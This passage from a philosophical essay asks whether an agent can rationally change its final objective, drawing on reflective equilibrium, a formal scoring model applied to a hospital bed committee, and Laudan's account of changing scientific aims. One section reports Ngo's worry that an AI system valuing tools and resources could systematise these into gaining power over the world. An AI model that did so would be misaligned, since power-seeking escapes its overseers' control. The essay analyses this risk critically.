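Rawls then collects their considered judgements and looks for an "explication" of them, a set of principles that would lead anyone who applied it intelligently and consistently to the same judgements, case by case. An explication fails on a case if it gives the wrong answer or none. Other things being equal, he prefers an explication with fewer principles, and he remarks that we gain nothing if every case requires its own principle.

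A successful explication is one reason to accept the principles, because the quirks of individual judges tend to cancel out over many people and cases. Rawls adds three tests. Competent judges should come to accept the principles after open discussion. The principles should resolve cases that people find difficult, including new ones, which he compares to a scientific theory's ability to predict unknown facts. And when a principle conflicts with a considered judgement, people should sometimes give up the judgement and keep the principle. For example, people often blame others for traits they could not have changed even if they had chosen to. When someone points out that this conflicts with a principle they accept, many decide they were wrong to blame them.

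This last test allows principles to correct the evidence as well as summarise it. Without a safeguard, an agent could save any principle by dismissing the judgements that conflict with it, so Rawls requires that competent judges, on reflection, feel the judgement to be the mistake. Ideally, they would also find an explanation for the mistake, such as a false belief or a bias.

Rawls wanted a way to settle conflicts between people's interests, and the principles he offered in 1951 cover only the justice of actions. The committee's question is of that kind. A teenager deciding whether to live for surgery or for jazz is asking about the value of activities, which Rawls sets aside, so his method has to be extended to apply to her final end.

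The method later became known as reflective equilibrium. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, credit Nelson Goodman with first proposing it, as a way of justifying rules of inference, and Rawls with naming it and bringing it into ethics. The later version accepts a wider range of evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* quotes Rawls in 1974 saying that people have considered judgements at every level of generality, so a general conviction, such as that no patient matters more than another, can also be evidence. The later version also routinely revises both judgements and principles. Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025), in *Reflective equilibrium*, describe a person who tries to systematise her initial views with a few principles and then adjusts both until they agree.

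### Smith on general desires

Rawls's method yields a judgement about which principle is best supported, but an agent could accept that judgement without pursuing anything new. Smith applies a similar method directly to desires. The blog post *Coherence and Rational Desires* (2005) quotes the central passage from *The Moral Problem*. We start with our many desires, specific and general, that we didn't derive from any more general desire. We then ask whether adding a further general desire that would justify and explain the specific ones would make the whole set "more systematically justifiable". If so, we have a reason to acquire that desire.

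The post illustrates the idea with an example it credits to Smith. Someone thinks three foods taste equally good, but he wants to eat only the first two. Unless something else distinguishes the third food, excluding it is arbitrary. His desires would make more sense if he wanted to eat good-tasting food in general, and he would then want the third as well.

Suppose a committee member wants the nineteen-year-old to live, and also wants a patient who has been ill since childhood to have some good years at last. A general desire that people should get a fair share of healthy life would explain both wishes. That would justify adding the desire even though it isn't a means of satisfying them, whereas Schmidtz's Kate chose surgery as a means to a career. The general desire also extends to patients the committee member hasn't met, so it could lead her to want things she didn't want before.

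Häggström's machine could learn that its actions increase suffering and still not care. Smith addresses this problem in *Ethics and the A Priori* (2004) by arguing that coherence connects belief with desire. Suppose a person believes that, if her desires were maximally coherent, she would want to do a certain thing in her circumstances. She is then more coherent if she does want to do it. Her capacity, as a rational creature, to have a coherent psychology moves her from the belief to the desire. This explains how evidence could change what an agent pursues without relying on a further desire, but only if the agent has that capacity, and Häggström could stipulate that his machine lacks it.

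Strandberg argues in *Neo-Humean rationality and two types of principles* that a new desire is rational because it actually makes the agent's desires more coherent, rather than because she would arrive at it by deliberating. He holds that the rational principle she uses in deliberation explains why the desire is rational, and that she might reason with a good principle and still fail to acquire the desire it supports. This view fits committees well, because an aim can remain better supported than its rivals even if the members run out of time or a forceful chair leads them astray.

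Smith's book also claimed that fully rational people would all end up with the same basic desires. In 2024 he conceded that his argument for this failed, but he still thinks we can criticise at least some desires for lacking generality, coherence or unity.

### Richardson on the best fit

Richardson tests a specification by its fit with the agent's other norms, which gives systematicity a somewhat different role. A norm at any level can support related norms or be challenged by them, so there is no fixed set of data against which a theory is tested.

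On this account, every member might accept the aim "do good for our patients". Saving the most lives is one way to specify that aim, and saving the most healthy years is another, so replacing lives with years also changes how the members specify a vaguer aim that they keep. The vaguer aim rules out giving the beds to the highest bidder, but it doesn't determine whether to save the most lives or the most healthy years. The members therefore have to ask which fits better with the rest of what they accept, including their verdicts, their duties to staff and the law.

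This is a realistic picture of how committees argue, but it requires the two sides to share a vaguer aim. Someone who gives up religion for politics may not have one definite enough to rule anything out. "Best fit" is also hard to apply when one specification suits the verdicts and another suits the general principles, because we then need to know what makes one overall fit better than another.

### A formal model

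Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, give an exact answer, in the form of a model that a computer can run. The model contains a fixed pool of sentences about some topic, together with their negations and a list of what follows from what. An agent's commitments are the sentences she accepts. Her theory is a consistent set of sentences from the same pool, called principles, and the theory's content is everything that follows from them. (One of their sample principles is that it is always obligatory to save the largest number of lives possible, which is more or less the committee's original aim.)

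The model scores a set of commitments C and a theory T on three measures, each with a maximum of 1. The first is account, which measures how closely the theory's content matches the commitments. A commitment that the theory contradicts or doesn't cover adds 1 to a total penalty D. A sentence in the theory's content on which the agent has no commitment adds 0.3. If N is the number of sentences in the pool, not counting negations separately, then

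$$A(C,T) = 1 - \left(\frac{D}{N}\right)^2$$

Because of the square, the first mismatch costs little and each further one costs more.

The second measure is systematicity. For a theory with p principles and c sentences in its content, it is

$$S(T) = 1 - \left(\frac{p-1}{c}\right)^2$$

A theory with a single principle therefore scores 1. Additional principles lower the score, but by less if the theory has a lot of content.

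The third is faithfulness, which compares the agent's present commitments with the initial ones, C<sub>0</sub>. It has the same form as account, with a penalty of 1 for each initial commitment that she has since denied or dropped. New commitments cost nothing. The overall score is a weighted sum:

$$Z = \alpha_A\,A(C,T) + \alpha_S\,S(T) + \alpha_F\,F(C \mid C_0)$$

The weights α can't be negative, and they add up to 1.

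The agent holds her commitments fixed and picks the theory that maximises the score Z, then holds that theory fixed and picks the commitments that maximise Z, repeating these steps until neither changes. This always ends, because there are finitely many combinations and every change raises Z.

One of their examples has seven sentences. The first, s<sub>1</sub>, implies s<sub>3</sub>, s<sub>4</sub>, s<sub>5</sub> and the negation of s<sub>6</sub>. The second, s<sub>2</sub>, implies s<sub>5</sub>, s<sub>6</sub>, s<sub>7</sub> and the negation of s<sub>4</sub>. The agent starts committed to s<sub>2</sub>, s<sub>3</sub>, s<sub>4</sub> and s<sub>5</sub>, without noticing that s<sub>2</sub> and s<sub>4</sub> conflict. The weights are 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.1 for faithfulness.

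She first adopts s<sub>1</sub> as her only principle. It accounts for three of her commitments but contradicts s<sub>2</sub>, for a penalty of 1. It also implies two sentences on which she had no commitment, for a penalty of 0.3 each. Account is therefore 1 − (1.6/7)², or about 0.948, while the other two measures are 1, so Z is about 0.982. She then changes her commitments to match the theory, which removes the contradiction by giving up s<sub>2</sub>, the commitment that was hardest to combine with the others. Account rises to 1, faithfulness falls to 1 − (1/7)², or about 0.980, and Z rises to about 0.998. No further change would increase Z.

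This procedure can stop before reaching the best combination because the agent changes only one half at a time. In 500 trials with random starting commitments, 95 per cent of the stopping points were the best available. When the three philosophers varied the weights at random instead, the figure was 88 per cent. Freivogel and Cacean have since examined such models numerically on a larger scale in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (2024).

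The model shows that "systematises better" can have a precise meaning. But the result can depend on the weights, and Beisbart and his colleagues leave open how to set them. A defender of reflective equilibrium might say that the method requires certain weights, that they depend on the topic, or that each agent may choose her own. Beisbart and his colleagues warn that the last option could make the method seem quite arbitrary. An agent could look for weights under which her favourite objective scores best. A justification for changing objectives would therefore be more secure if it didn't depend on the weights.

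### The committee's scores

Suppose the hospital committee has ten considered verdicts from cases it has dealt with. The cases and scores below are invented. The members compare four objectives:

- **L: save the most lives.** This is a single principle.
- **Q: save the most healthy life-years.** One principle gives the value of a year in each state of health, and another requires the greatest total.
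- **P: save the most lives, with listed exceptions.** The exceptions are for patients with less than two years to live, for patients who will never regain consciousness, and for ties, which go to the patient with a lifelong illness. That makes four principles.
- **R: save healthy life-years, with priority to the worst off.** R values a year in each state of health as Q does. Its second principle requires the greatest weighted total, where a year counts for more if the patient has had fewer healthy years so far.

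An objective fits a verdict if it implies the same answer. As in Rawls's test, giving no answer counts as a failure.

| Verdict | L | Q | P | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five cases: treat more patients, not fewer, when all are alike in age, health and prospects | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Treat two patients with ten good years ahead of them, not one who would live thirty years, almost all unconscious | yes | yes | yes | yes |
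| Treat the nineteen-year-old, not the two patients in their late eighties | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Treat one patient who would recover fully, not two who would live for years without regaining consciousness | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Treat a patient ill since childhood who would gain nine healthy years, not one of the same age, always well, who would gain ten | no | no | yes | yes |
| Treat a nurse who caught her infection on the ward, not a similar patient who would gain slightly more | no | no | no | no |
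| **Verdicts fitted** | **6** | **8** | **9** | **9** |
| **Principles** | **1** | **2** | **4** | **2** |

Suppose the reforming member has persuaded her colleagues to adopt Q, and someone now proposes R. The change would be a mistake if judged by Q alone, because R would sometimes lead the committee to save nine healthy years when it could have saved ten.

But the members also have their verdicts. R fits all eight verdicts that Q fits and one more, and it uses the same number of principles. A member who cares mostly about fit will prefer R. A member who cares mostly about simplicity will also prefer R if she cares even slightly about fit, because R and Q are equally simple. They can therefore agree on the change without agreeing on how to weigh fit against simplicity. They would need to settle that question to compare L with Q, because Q fits more verdicts than L but uses more principles.

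We can check this with the formal model. To keep the arithmetic simple, count only the ten verdicts and leave the principles themselves out of the pool. Q conflicts with two verdicts, so its account is 1 − (2/10)² = 0.96. R conflicts with one, so its account is 1 − (1/10)² = 0.99. They have the same systematicity, since each uses two principles to answer all ten cases. Faithfulness is also the same, because the members haven't changed any of their verdicts. When we subtract one overall score from the other, the equal terms cancel:

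$$Z_R - Z_Q = \alpha_A\,(0.99 - 0.96) = 0.03\,\alpha_A$$

This is positive whenever that account has any weight. All three ways of setting the weights favour R, so the committee doesn't have to choose between them.

Smith similarly counts one theory of what agents have reason to do as better than another, for the time being, if it explains at least as much with less. The committee's change differs in that R explains more with the same amount.

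The step from Q to R relies partly on R gaining a verdict without losing any. If R had gained two and lost one, the totals would still be nine and eight, but the members would have to decide whether the lost verdict mattered more than the two gained. They might, for instance, be more certain of the original verdict about the nineteen-year-old than of any two of the others.

The principles also have to be counted fairly. Under R, the committee must say how much more a year counts for someone who has had few healthy ones, and a critic could say this is really a third principle. The formal model would not show this, because it includes the number of principles but not how complicated each one is. Beisbart and his colleagues suggest leaving complicated principles out of the pool. I think the critic's point is reasonable if the members need an elaborate table of weights, but weaker if a simple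 rule will do. If R really needed three principles, it would still fit better but would be less simple, and the members would again have to weigh fit against simplicity.

R also leaves the verdict about the nurse unexplained. The members might decide that loyalty to a colleague had biased them, or keep the verdict and go on looking for a better objective. Neither response would give them a reason to return to Q, because Q gets that case wrong too.

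### Ngo's value systematization

People may change their values in roughly this way without drawing up a table. In *Value systematization*, Richard Ngo defines the process as an agent learning to represent its previous values as examples or special cases of simpler and broader ones. He compares it to the way physicists came to see Newtonian mechanics as a special case of general relativity. His clearest example is utilitarians, who start with much the same moral intuitions as other people and come to care primarily about maximising welfare, which accounts for many of those intuitions. A more ordinary example is someone whose many separate worries about damage to nature become a general commitment to environmentalism.

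Ngo thinks systematising values involves a trade-off between simplicity and conservatism, his term for preserving the agent's existing values and goals. He suggests that utilitarianism appeals mainly to people who care far more about simplicity than about conservatism. He also describes the opposite process, value concretization, in which a broad value becomes narrower. For example, someone who wants to do good in general may end up caring mostly about one cause.

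These descriptions are plausible, and they suggest that the proposal doesn't require anything alien to people. But, as with the car-crash survivor, explaining a change doesn't justify it. If simple values are easier to learn or remember, people may drift towards them for that reason alone. Ngo's account covers both this kind of change and changes that an agent makes because of the evidence.

His main concern is that systematisation could go badly. He expects early advanced AI systems to acquire a mixture of values during training, including some that their users would approve of. Systematising them might produce benevolence towards others. But a system that valued curiosity, gaining access to more tools and stockpiling resources might systematise these into gaining power over the world. Like benevolence, gaining power is a simpler and broader value that covers several earlier ones. If systematisation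 were enough to justify a value, it would therefore justify gaining power.

Ngo says that when we systematise beliefs, we balance simplicity against matching the data, and when we systematise values, we balance it against keeping our existing values and goals. Systematising values differs from the committee's case because the values and goals an agent tries to keep are not automatically evidence. The committee members treat their verdicts as evidence because they reached them carefully and without relying on the objective they were testing. A system's liking for resources, however, may be only a habit that its training happened to reward.

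Conservatism of Ngo's kind would also give Q a new advantage, simply because the committee already aims at Q. Faithfulness in the formal model, by contrast, protects the agent's initial commitments and gives her theory no credit for being the one she holds. If keeping the current objective counted as a separate standard, R would no longer do at least as well as Q on every standard, and the members would again have to weight the standards. To justify the change, they have to treat their verdicts as evidence and their current objective as only one attempt to account for that evidence.

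Describing how people systematise also doesn't tell us when they ought to. Ngo observes that we rarely feel an urge to systematise our taste in food. The man in Smith's example also feels no urge to systematise, but Smith thinks we can still criticise him.

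## Have the sciences changed their aims for good reasons?

Scientists have sometimes changed their aims, and they often argued openly about whether to do so. Many natural philosophers, as scientists used to call themselves, worked to show the perfection of nature and so the wisdom of its creator. Hardly anyone would now give that as the aim of a research project. In *Science and Values* (1984), Larry Laudan developed the fullest account of how such changes could be rational. He wanted to show that scientists can have good reasons for changing their aims even without a fixed highest standard.

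Laudan wrote only about epistemic aims, such as prediction, explanation and truth, which concern the quality of our beliefs. The hospital committee's aim is not epistemic. But if scientists have replaced an aim for good reasons without appealing to a higher one, then such a change is at least possible.

### Aims, methods and theories

Laudan thought that earlier philosophers of science, despite their many disagreements, shared a hierarchical model of justification. *Normative naturalism and the challenge of relativism* (Sankey, 1996) describes three levels in this model, with claims about matters of fact at the bottom, methods above them, and aims at the top. In this model, scientists settle a dispute at one level by appealing to the level above.

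Suppose two doctors disagree about whether a drug works. They can settle this by running a trial if they both trust trials. If one of them would rather rely on experienced physicians, they can ask which method better serves their aim, such as predicting what will happen to the next patient. But if one doctor wants to predict and the other wants to understand how the disease works, they have no higher level to appeal to, and on the hierarchical model they can only report that they want different things.

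Laudan proposed a "reticulated" model instead, in which the three levels form a network and each can correct the others. Discoveries can change methods. Once doctors learned that many patients feel better after taking a sugar pill, they had a reason to compare new drugs with sugar pills rather than with no treatment. Discoveries and methods can also count against an aim, for example by showing that nobody could achieve it.

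On Laudan's model, everything can be revised, but not all at once. *Normative Naturalism and Epistemic Relativism* (Freedman, 2006) describes scientists as keeping one or two levels fixed while they question another. Schmidtz recommended something similar for a person's ends, and reflective equilibrium also involves revising principles and verdicts in light of each other. Laudan's model differs mainly in the weight it gives to facts about what people can achieve.

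### Two tests for an aim

Laudan's first test is whether an aim can be realised, because he thought it irrational to pursue an aim without some grounds for believing it achievable. Iranzo (1995), in *Epistemic Values in Science*, distinguishes the three ways in which Laudan thought an aim could fail this test.

An aim can fail because logic or the laws of nature rule it out. Laudan's example is infallible knowledge. A physical law covers every place and time, but observers can check only a few of them, so they can never be certain that it has no exceptions. An aim can also fail because its supporters can't define it clearly, which Laudan thought was true of simplicity and elegance. Or they may define it clearly but be unable to tell whether they have achieved it. Laudan placed truth in this last group, because he thought scientists could define truth but could not recognise a true theory.

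Aims for a hospital can fail in the same ways. The committee has too few beds to give one to everyone who needs one. It may be unable to say what "respecting patients' dignity" requires when two patients need the same bed. And it can't tell which of two nineteen-year-olds will do more good over a lifetime. Saving the most lives and saving the most years of life both seem to pass, although the committee could count the lives it had saved by spring but would have to wait decades to count the years.

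Iranzo thinks Laudan rejects simplicity too quickly. Scientists use the word for several things, such as having fewer kinds of entity or fewer basic laws, and we could define each separately and test it as a possible aim. He also doubts that scientists pursue simplicity for its own sake. They may value it as a sign that a theory will predict or explain well, and in that case giving it up would be only a change of means.

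The second test is whether an aim agrees with the theories and practice its holders accept. Scientists sometimes profess one aim but prefer theories that nobody seriously pursuing it would choose. They then have a reason to change something, though not necessarily the aim. According to Freedman, Laudan nearly drops this test in his later writings and relies on realisability. But of the two tests, this one is closer to the proposal about systematising evidence, because scientists' preferences among theories play much the same role as the committee's verdicts about patients.

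### Theories about things nobody could observe

Laudan's main example of the second test begins in the eighteenth century, when most natural philosophers believed they were following Newton. They held that science should generalise from observation and should not speculate about hidden causes. This aim excluded theories about unobservable things.

Some of them proposed such theories anyway. David Hartley explained sensation and memory by tiny vibrations in the nerves and brain. Georges-Louis Lesage explained gravity by a rain of invisible particles from every direction. Two bodies partly shelter each other from the rain, so the particles push them together. Roger Boscovich thought that matter consists of points without size, which attract or repel each other depending on their distance.

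Nobody could have reached these theories by generalising from observed cases, since there were none. Critics complained about this, but Hartley, Lesage and Boscovich kept their theories and defended a method that suited them, now called the hypothetico-deductive method. A scientist using it supposes that a hypothesis is true, works out what people should then observe, and checks whether they do.

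By then other researchers were also using unobservable things to explain their observations. Chemists attributed burning to a substance called phlogiston, and Benjamin Franklin attributed electrical effects to an invisible fluid. In the nineteenth century John Herschel and William Whewell argued that the official aim conflicted with the aim implicit in the theories scientists preferred. They strongly supported theories about unobservable things, and scientists gave up the old aim.

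Herschel and Whewell therefore cited, as evidence against scientists' stated aims, the theories that scientists accepted. This evidence meets one of Rawls's conditions for considered judgements. Someone who prefers Franklin's theory despite believing that science should avoid invisible fluids can't have derived that preference from the belief. The evidence also came from several fields, so critics could not easily dismiss it as the quirk of one group.

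However, the clash alone did not show whether to revise the aim or the theories. Scientists could have restored agreement by dropping every theory about unobservable things. Iranzo says that no general rule determines what to revise in such cases, and he worries that the test may merely justify afterwards whatever change the scientific community has made. He suggests a more careful version, on which an aim becomes open to revision when theories and methods keep clashing with it despite repeated attempts to bring them into line. This is better, because a single clash could easily be a mistake. But a strict believer in the old aim could still regard all the popular theories about invisible fluids as mistakes, however many there were. To answer this objection, Herschel and Whewell would have needed to show that the theories were worth keeping, for example because they explained and predicted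 things that nobody could explain or predict without them.

Laudan's other historical example is the Cartesian aim of intelligibility. Followers of Descartes wanted science to explain puzzling things in terms of what we understand better. They objected to Newton's gravity because it acts across empty space, which they found much harder to understand than one body pushing another. By the 1740s, Laudan says, they could not convincingly show that pushing was any easier to understand. Despite hard work, no available physical theory had got rid of every suspicious notion, and Laudan thinks it had become more reasonable to give up the aim.

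### Bohr and Einstein

Folse applied the model to a more recent dispute in *Laudan’s Model of Axiological Change and the Bohr-Einstein Debate* (1990). He found the model attractive partly because it encourages historians to compare the means scientists use with the ends they profess.

Albert Einstein wanted physics to describe what exists whether or not anyone measures it. Niels Bohr thought quantum theory had made such a description of atoms impossible, and that physicists should aim instead for a clear account of what they find in a given experimental arrangement. In Laudan's terms, Bohr used an accepted theory to argue that an aim could not be realised. Einstein accepted the theory's predictions but kept his aim, and concluded that the theory was incomplete.

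Both responses remove the conflict. Bohr's argument is also less decisive than an appeal to the laws of nature might suggest, because it depends on how one interprets quantum theory. In 1952 David Bohm published a version of the theory in which particles always have definite positions, and it gives the same predictions as the standard version. Many physicists dislike Bohm's version for other reasons, but its existence makes it hard to say that quantum theory proved Einstein's aim impossible.

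### Is realisability itself a value?

Laudan was a naturalist about scientific method, meaning he thought evidence about the world should decide what the rules of inquiry are. Gerald Doppelt, Harvey Siegel and Alexander Rosenberg objected that his test of realisability is not a rule that evidence can decide. Siegel argued that we can investigate whether an aim is out of reach, but that no such investigation establishes that people ought not to pursue unreachable aims.

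Freedman, in *Laudan's Naturalistic Axiology*, defends Laudan by distinguishing two senses of naturalism. A naturalist may reject claims to knowledge that do not rest on experience, or may reject values altogether. Laudan is a naturalist only in the first sense, so he can use values as long as he finds out empirically which ones scientists use. He reports that scientists regularly criticise one another for pursuing goals that cannot be achieved.

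This defence shows that a naturalist can include the test in a description of scientific practice, but not that scientists are right to use it, any more than the popularity of bloodletting showed that it cured people. Freedman addresses this point in her later paper, saying that a naturalist has to take prescriptions directly from descriptions. She cites Thomas Kuhn, who argued that scientists should behave roughly as they do if they want to improve scientific knowledge. But this advice depends on wanting to improve scientific knowledge, which is also an aim.

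She then asks what Laudan could mean by calling it irrational to pursue an unrealisable aim. He might mean that this is part of what "rational" means. But then the test of realisability would rest on the meaning of a word rather than on evidence, and we don't usually call people irrational for working towards world peace. He might mean that scientists have always used the test, but he denied that they had dropped every abandoned aim because they thought it unrealisable. The remaining possibility is that the test belongs to particular scientific traditions and could change along with their other standards.

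Freedman accepts this last reading and its consequences. Members of one tradition can still distinguish good reasons for changing an aim from bad ones, because they share enough standards. But when two traditions have conflicting standards, we have no neutral way to rank them. She thinks naturalists lose little here, since they never believed in a neutral viewpoint. The loss is greater for people who want to justify a change to others who don't already share their standards.

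Laudan may not have needed to prove as much as his critics supposed. *“Relativism, naturalism and reticulation” (1987) e os elementos desta análise* (Bassani, 2025) discusses Laudan's reply to Doppelt, in which Laudan says he had only meant to show that reason can sometimes settle disputes about aims. He firmly suspected that scientists had changed some of their aims without justification. Doppelt called this position moderate relativism, and Laudan wondered why it wasn't called moderate rationalism.

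### Unreachable ideals and bad aims

Cíntora (1999), in *Critical Comments on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Aims*, argues that the test of realisability excludes aims it ought to allow. He concedes that it may be irrational to pursue aims we can't even approach. But people can approach full social justice, complete self-knowledge or the whole truth about some subject without ever reaching them, and Cíntora calls such aims ideals. He adds that we often can't replace an ideal with something more modest, because we don't know how much less would be good enough. A hospital that aims for no avoidable deaths will probably never achieve that, but it would be strange to aim for eleven a year instead.

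Cíntora also defends aims that people can't define clearly. We can pursue wisdom by avoiding foolishness, and truth by eliminating errors, even if we have no good definition of wisdom and no sure sign of truth.

He seems right about ideals, but Laudan could accept much of this. In a passage that Iranzo quotes, Laudan asks for a way to detect that a goal has been realised "or is coming closer to realization". The hospital can count its avoidable deaths each year, so its ideal would pass. But this weaker version of the test excludes very little because, as Cíntora notes, people seldom value an aim they can't even approach.

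Many bad aims are achievable. Cíntora mentions gathering data at random, looking for false theories, and looking for theories that agree with a literal reading of the Torah. Researchers could succeed at any of these, and the first two are quite easy.

Laudan also requires that a new aim for science allow us to go on counting as scientific much of the work that we properly regard as exemplary. Researchers who wanted only random data would have to disown nearly everything Newton did, so their aim fails. But Laudan then has to say what makes Newton's work exemplary. He appeals to standards of success that people recognise before they do any philosophy. By these standards, doctors succeed to the extent that they can predict and alter the course of common diseases, and astronomers to the extent that they can predict where the planets will be.

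Cíntora replies that Laudan has made prediction and control the supreme aims of science, by using them to judge all the others, without justifying them. A creationist could choose different exemplary work and different standards of success. The reply is especially awkward for Laudan because he had given up a similar method. *Laudan, Intuition and Normative Naturalism* (Sankey 2020) documents that Laudan once tested theories of scientific method against intuitions about episodes in the history of science, and later rejected that approach.

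The committee openly treats considered verdicts as evidence and never claimed to do without judgements about cases, so its position is less awkward than Laudan's. But Cíntora's creationist is still a problem for it, because another committee might start from very different verdicts that support a very different aim.

People who share the same values may still weigh them differently. Cíntora imagines two sixteenth-century astronomers who both value simplicity and agreement with the rest of physics. The one who cares more about simplicity prefers Copernicus's system, in which the earth moves, while the one who cares more about agreement with Aristotle's physics keeps the earth at the centre. Kuhn had made a similar point about the standards scientists use to choose theories. Laudan requires a scientist's aims to be consistent with one another, but he gives no way to decide which should yield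 when they conflict.

### Does progress require a fixed standard?

John Worrall made a more general objection in his review of *Science and Values*. He argued that if every principle for evaluating theories can change, we can say only that science has progressed by the standards we happen to accept now. People with other standards could deny that it has progressed, and neither side would be right. Worrall concluded that some core of scientific method must stay fixed, because he saw relativism as the only alternative.

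Laudan answered that keeping a standard fixed does nothing to justify it. Even if everyone since the beginning of science had reasoned by the same rules, a sceptic could still ask what was good about those rules. And if we could show that our present methods are better than others, it wouldn't matter that people used different ones three centuries ago.

Worrall replied that nobody can fully meet the sceptic's demand, because it leads to the same regress that the committee faced over its aims. He accepts an unsupported stopping point and thinks we must simply assert certain basic principles of rationality.

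Laudan's later work on method contains a partial answer. He rewrote rules of method as conditional claims about means and ends. Karl Popper told scientists to avoid ad hoc hypotheses, which are additions made only to save a theory. Laudan restated this as advice to avoid them if one wants to develop very risky theories. We can then check whether people who follow the advice do develop riskier theories. Sankey thinks that this gives rules of method a real justification, but that Worrall's regress returns at a later stage. The limitation appears even sooner for an agent changing its aim, because the evidence supports the method only for people who already want risky theories.

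Laudan seems right that lasting a long time doesn't justify a standard, and Worrall seems right that we can't compare two things without a standard that applies to both. But the shared standard doesn't have to be permanent. Herschel and his opponents all wanted theories to agree with observation, so they had a common standard to argue from. It would have been just as useful to them if scientists had stopped caring about it a century later.

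The case for a fixed standard is stronger when we consider a long series of changes. Suppose a community moves from one aim to another because the second does better by the standards its members share. A generation later their standards have changed, and the first aim does better by the new ones, so they return to it. They had a good reason for each change when they made it, but they now have the same aim they started with, and it would be odd to call the whole sequence progress.

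The method of hypothesis has a somewhat similar history. It flourished in the seventeenth century alongside theories about minute particles, lost favour in the first half of the eighteenth as Newton's ideas spread, and then revived. Laudan's *Science and hypothesis* examines how it eventually became the orthodox view of scientific method. To call the revival an improvement and not just a return of fashion, we would have to point to something that had grown in the meantime, such as the range of phenomena scientists could predict, which is a standard that applies to all three periods. So Worrall's demand is reasonable for claims about progress over centuries, but someone can justify a single change with whatever standards both sides share at the time.

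### Making the tests revisable

Laudan claims that everything can change, but his own tests, realisability and coherence, appear to be exceptions. One repair is to treat them as rules of rationality or scientific method that scientists can revise like any other.

We can easily imagine evidence against the first test. Hennig Brand discovered phosphorus in 1669 while looking for the philosopher's stone, which was supposed to turn other metals into gold. If researchers with impossible aims regularly made more discoveries than those with sensible aims, that would be a reason to relax the test, but only for people who wanted discoveries. Under the repaired model, scientists can question each standard in turn, but they always need another standard to do so.

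The test of coherence is harder to revise. Freedman imagines a future tradition that welcomes tension between its aims, methods and theories, perhaps as a sign of its members' diversity. Such a tradition could exist, but its members could no longer object to an aim, as Herschel and Whewell did, on the grounds that it clashes with their practice.

### What should replace a discredited aim?

If Herschel and Whewell were right to reject the old aim, scientists could then have aimed at true accounts of unobservable things, or only at theories that predict what people observe, treating invisible fluids and particles as useful devices. The test of coherence doesn't clearly favour either aim, because scientists could go on using theories about unobservable things under either one.

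Laudan thought that truth, as an aim of science, failed the test of realisability. He pointed out that the phlogiston theory, the theory that heat is a fluid, and the theory that disease comes from an imbalance of humours were once successful, and scientists now consider them false. He concluded that success is not a reliable sign of truth. In the reply that Bassani discusses, he adds that scientists lose nothing by giving up an aim they never achieved. He preferred the aim of solving empirical and conceptual problems.

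Iranzo disagrees. He argues that a theory is probably at least partly right about what exists if it predicts well, explains a lot, and also works in areas it wasn't designed for. Scientists could then get closer to the truth even if they later replaced every theory they now hold. He also argues that solving problems is no clearer an aim than getting closer to the truth. Scientists must decide what counts as a single problem and how much each one matters, and he expects they would have to rely on intuition.

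So even philosophers who think that aims should be achievable and agree with scientific practice can disagree about what scientists should aim at. Iranzo calls the results of Laudan's account "rather meagre". They are more useful for criticising an old aim than for choosing a new one, and the same is true for the committee. Its verdicts count against the aim of saving the most lives, but Laudan's tests alone don't settle which of the two healthy-years aims should replace it, because both are achievable and neither agrees with every verdict.

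## Does appeal to epistemic standards avoid a higher-order criterion?

Suppose the committee now replaces Q, the aim of saving the most healthy years of life, with R, which also gives priority to the worst off. The members prefer R because it fits one more of their verdicts than Q does, with the same number of principles. Fit and simplicity are standards distinct from Q and R, and the members used them to judge that R is better supported. If any separate standard used to compare aims in this way counts as a higher-order criterion, the members used one.

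People who say that a change of objective needs a higher-order criterion often have something more demanding in mind, though. They could mean any of these:

- a further objective, which the agent promotes by choosing between the other two
- a ranking of all objectives from best to worst
- a standard that nobody could ever revise
- any standard at all

The committee did not use a ranking of all objectives. Its members learned that R has more support than Q without learning how either compares with a life of surgery or jazz, or even with saving the most lives. Similarly, someone can lift two suitcases and tell which is heavier without ranking any other luggage.

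Everyone needs some standard, because judging one thing better than another means judging it better in some respect, and that respect is a standard. Even instrumentalists use standards to judge means. If using a standard were enough to defeat a justification, every justification would fail, including the committee's justification for keeping Q. A sceptic might accept that conclusion, but it gives nobody a reason to prefer the old aim to the new one.

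It is harder to say whether the committee avoided a further objective and a standard that nobody could revise.

### Evidence and benefit

A patient may be more likely to recover if she believes she will. That is a good reason for her to want the belief, but it is not much evidence that the belief is true, especially if her chances are poor either way. The philosopher Patrick Bondy, quoted in Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, defines an evidential reason for a belief as one that indicates the belief is true.

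McMullin (1983), in *Values in Science*, gives a medical example of the same distinction. A doctor is deciding whether to give a patient a drug that may be toxic but is his only chance of recovery. She has to consider what is at stake for him in making that decision, but the stakes have no bearing on whether the drug would be toxic for him.

The committee can ask two similar questions about R: how well the evidence supports it and how much good adopting it would do. The verdict about the patient who has been ill since childhood gives the committee a reason of the first kind, and a donor's offer of ten beds if it adopts R gives it a reason of the second kind. The argument for goal integrity concerned only benefit, which the maximiser measured in paperclips. An agent needs an objective to measure benefits, and its present one is the obvious choice. If support is separate from benefit, the agent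 can assess it without first choosing an objective. This is the best reason to think that the proposal avoids a further objective.

Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't cleanly separate epistemic standards from other values. Before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a poison, we demand strong evidence, because a mistake could be fatal. How much evidence is enough therefore depends on what we value. McMullin answers that "accept" is ambiguous. A scientist may accept a theory as the best supported of those available, or may approve it as a basis for action, and only approving it for action requires her to consider the consequences of being wrong.

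This reply defends the committee's judgement that R has more support than Q. It gives less support to the decision to adopt R, because the committee will use R to allocate beds, which is an action. The members may need to judge how bad it would be to adopt R mistakenly, which requires some measure of badness. A mistaken change wastes healthy years if judged by Q, and a mistaken refusal, if judged by R, wrongs people who have already had less than others. But keeping Q is also an action and carries the same kind of risk. If the committee has to act on one of the two and the risks are roughly equal, it seems reasonable to act on the one with more support. If the risks are very unequal, the evidence alone won't settle what to do.

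Bondy's own account raises another worry. According to Syndicate, he treats an epistemic reason as a kind of reason for doing something, namely believing. We usually have reasons for doing things because of what we want, so perhaps the evidence matters to the committee only because its members want true beliefs, which is a further objective. But evidence doesn't seem to depend on wanting the truth. A member who dreads finding out that she wronged a patient may have a reason not to read his notes, but once she has read them, she has evidence that she did, and her dread doesn't weaken it.

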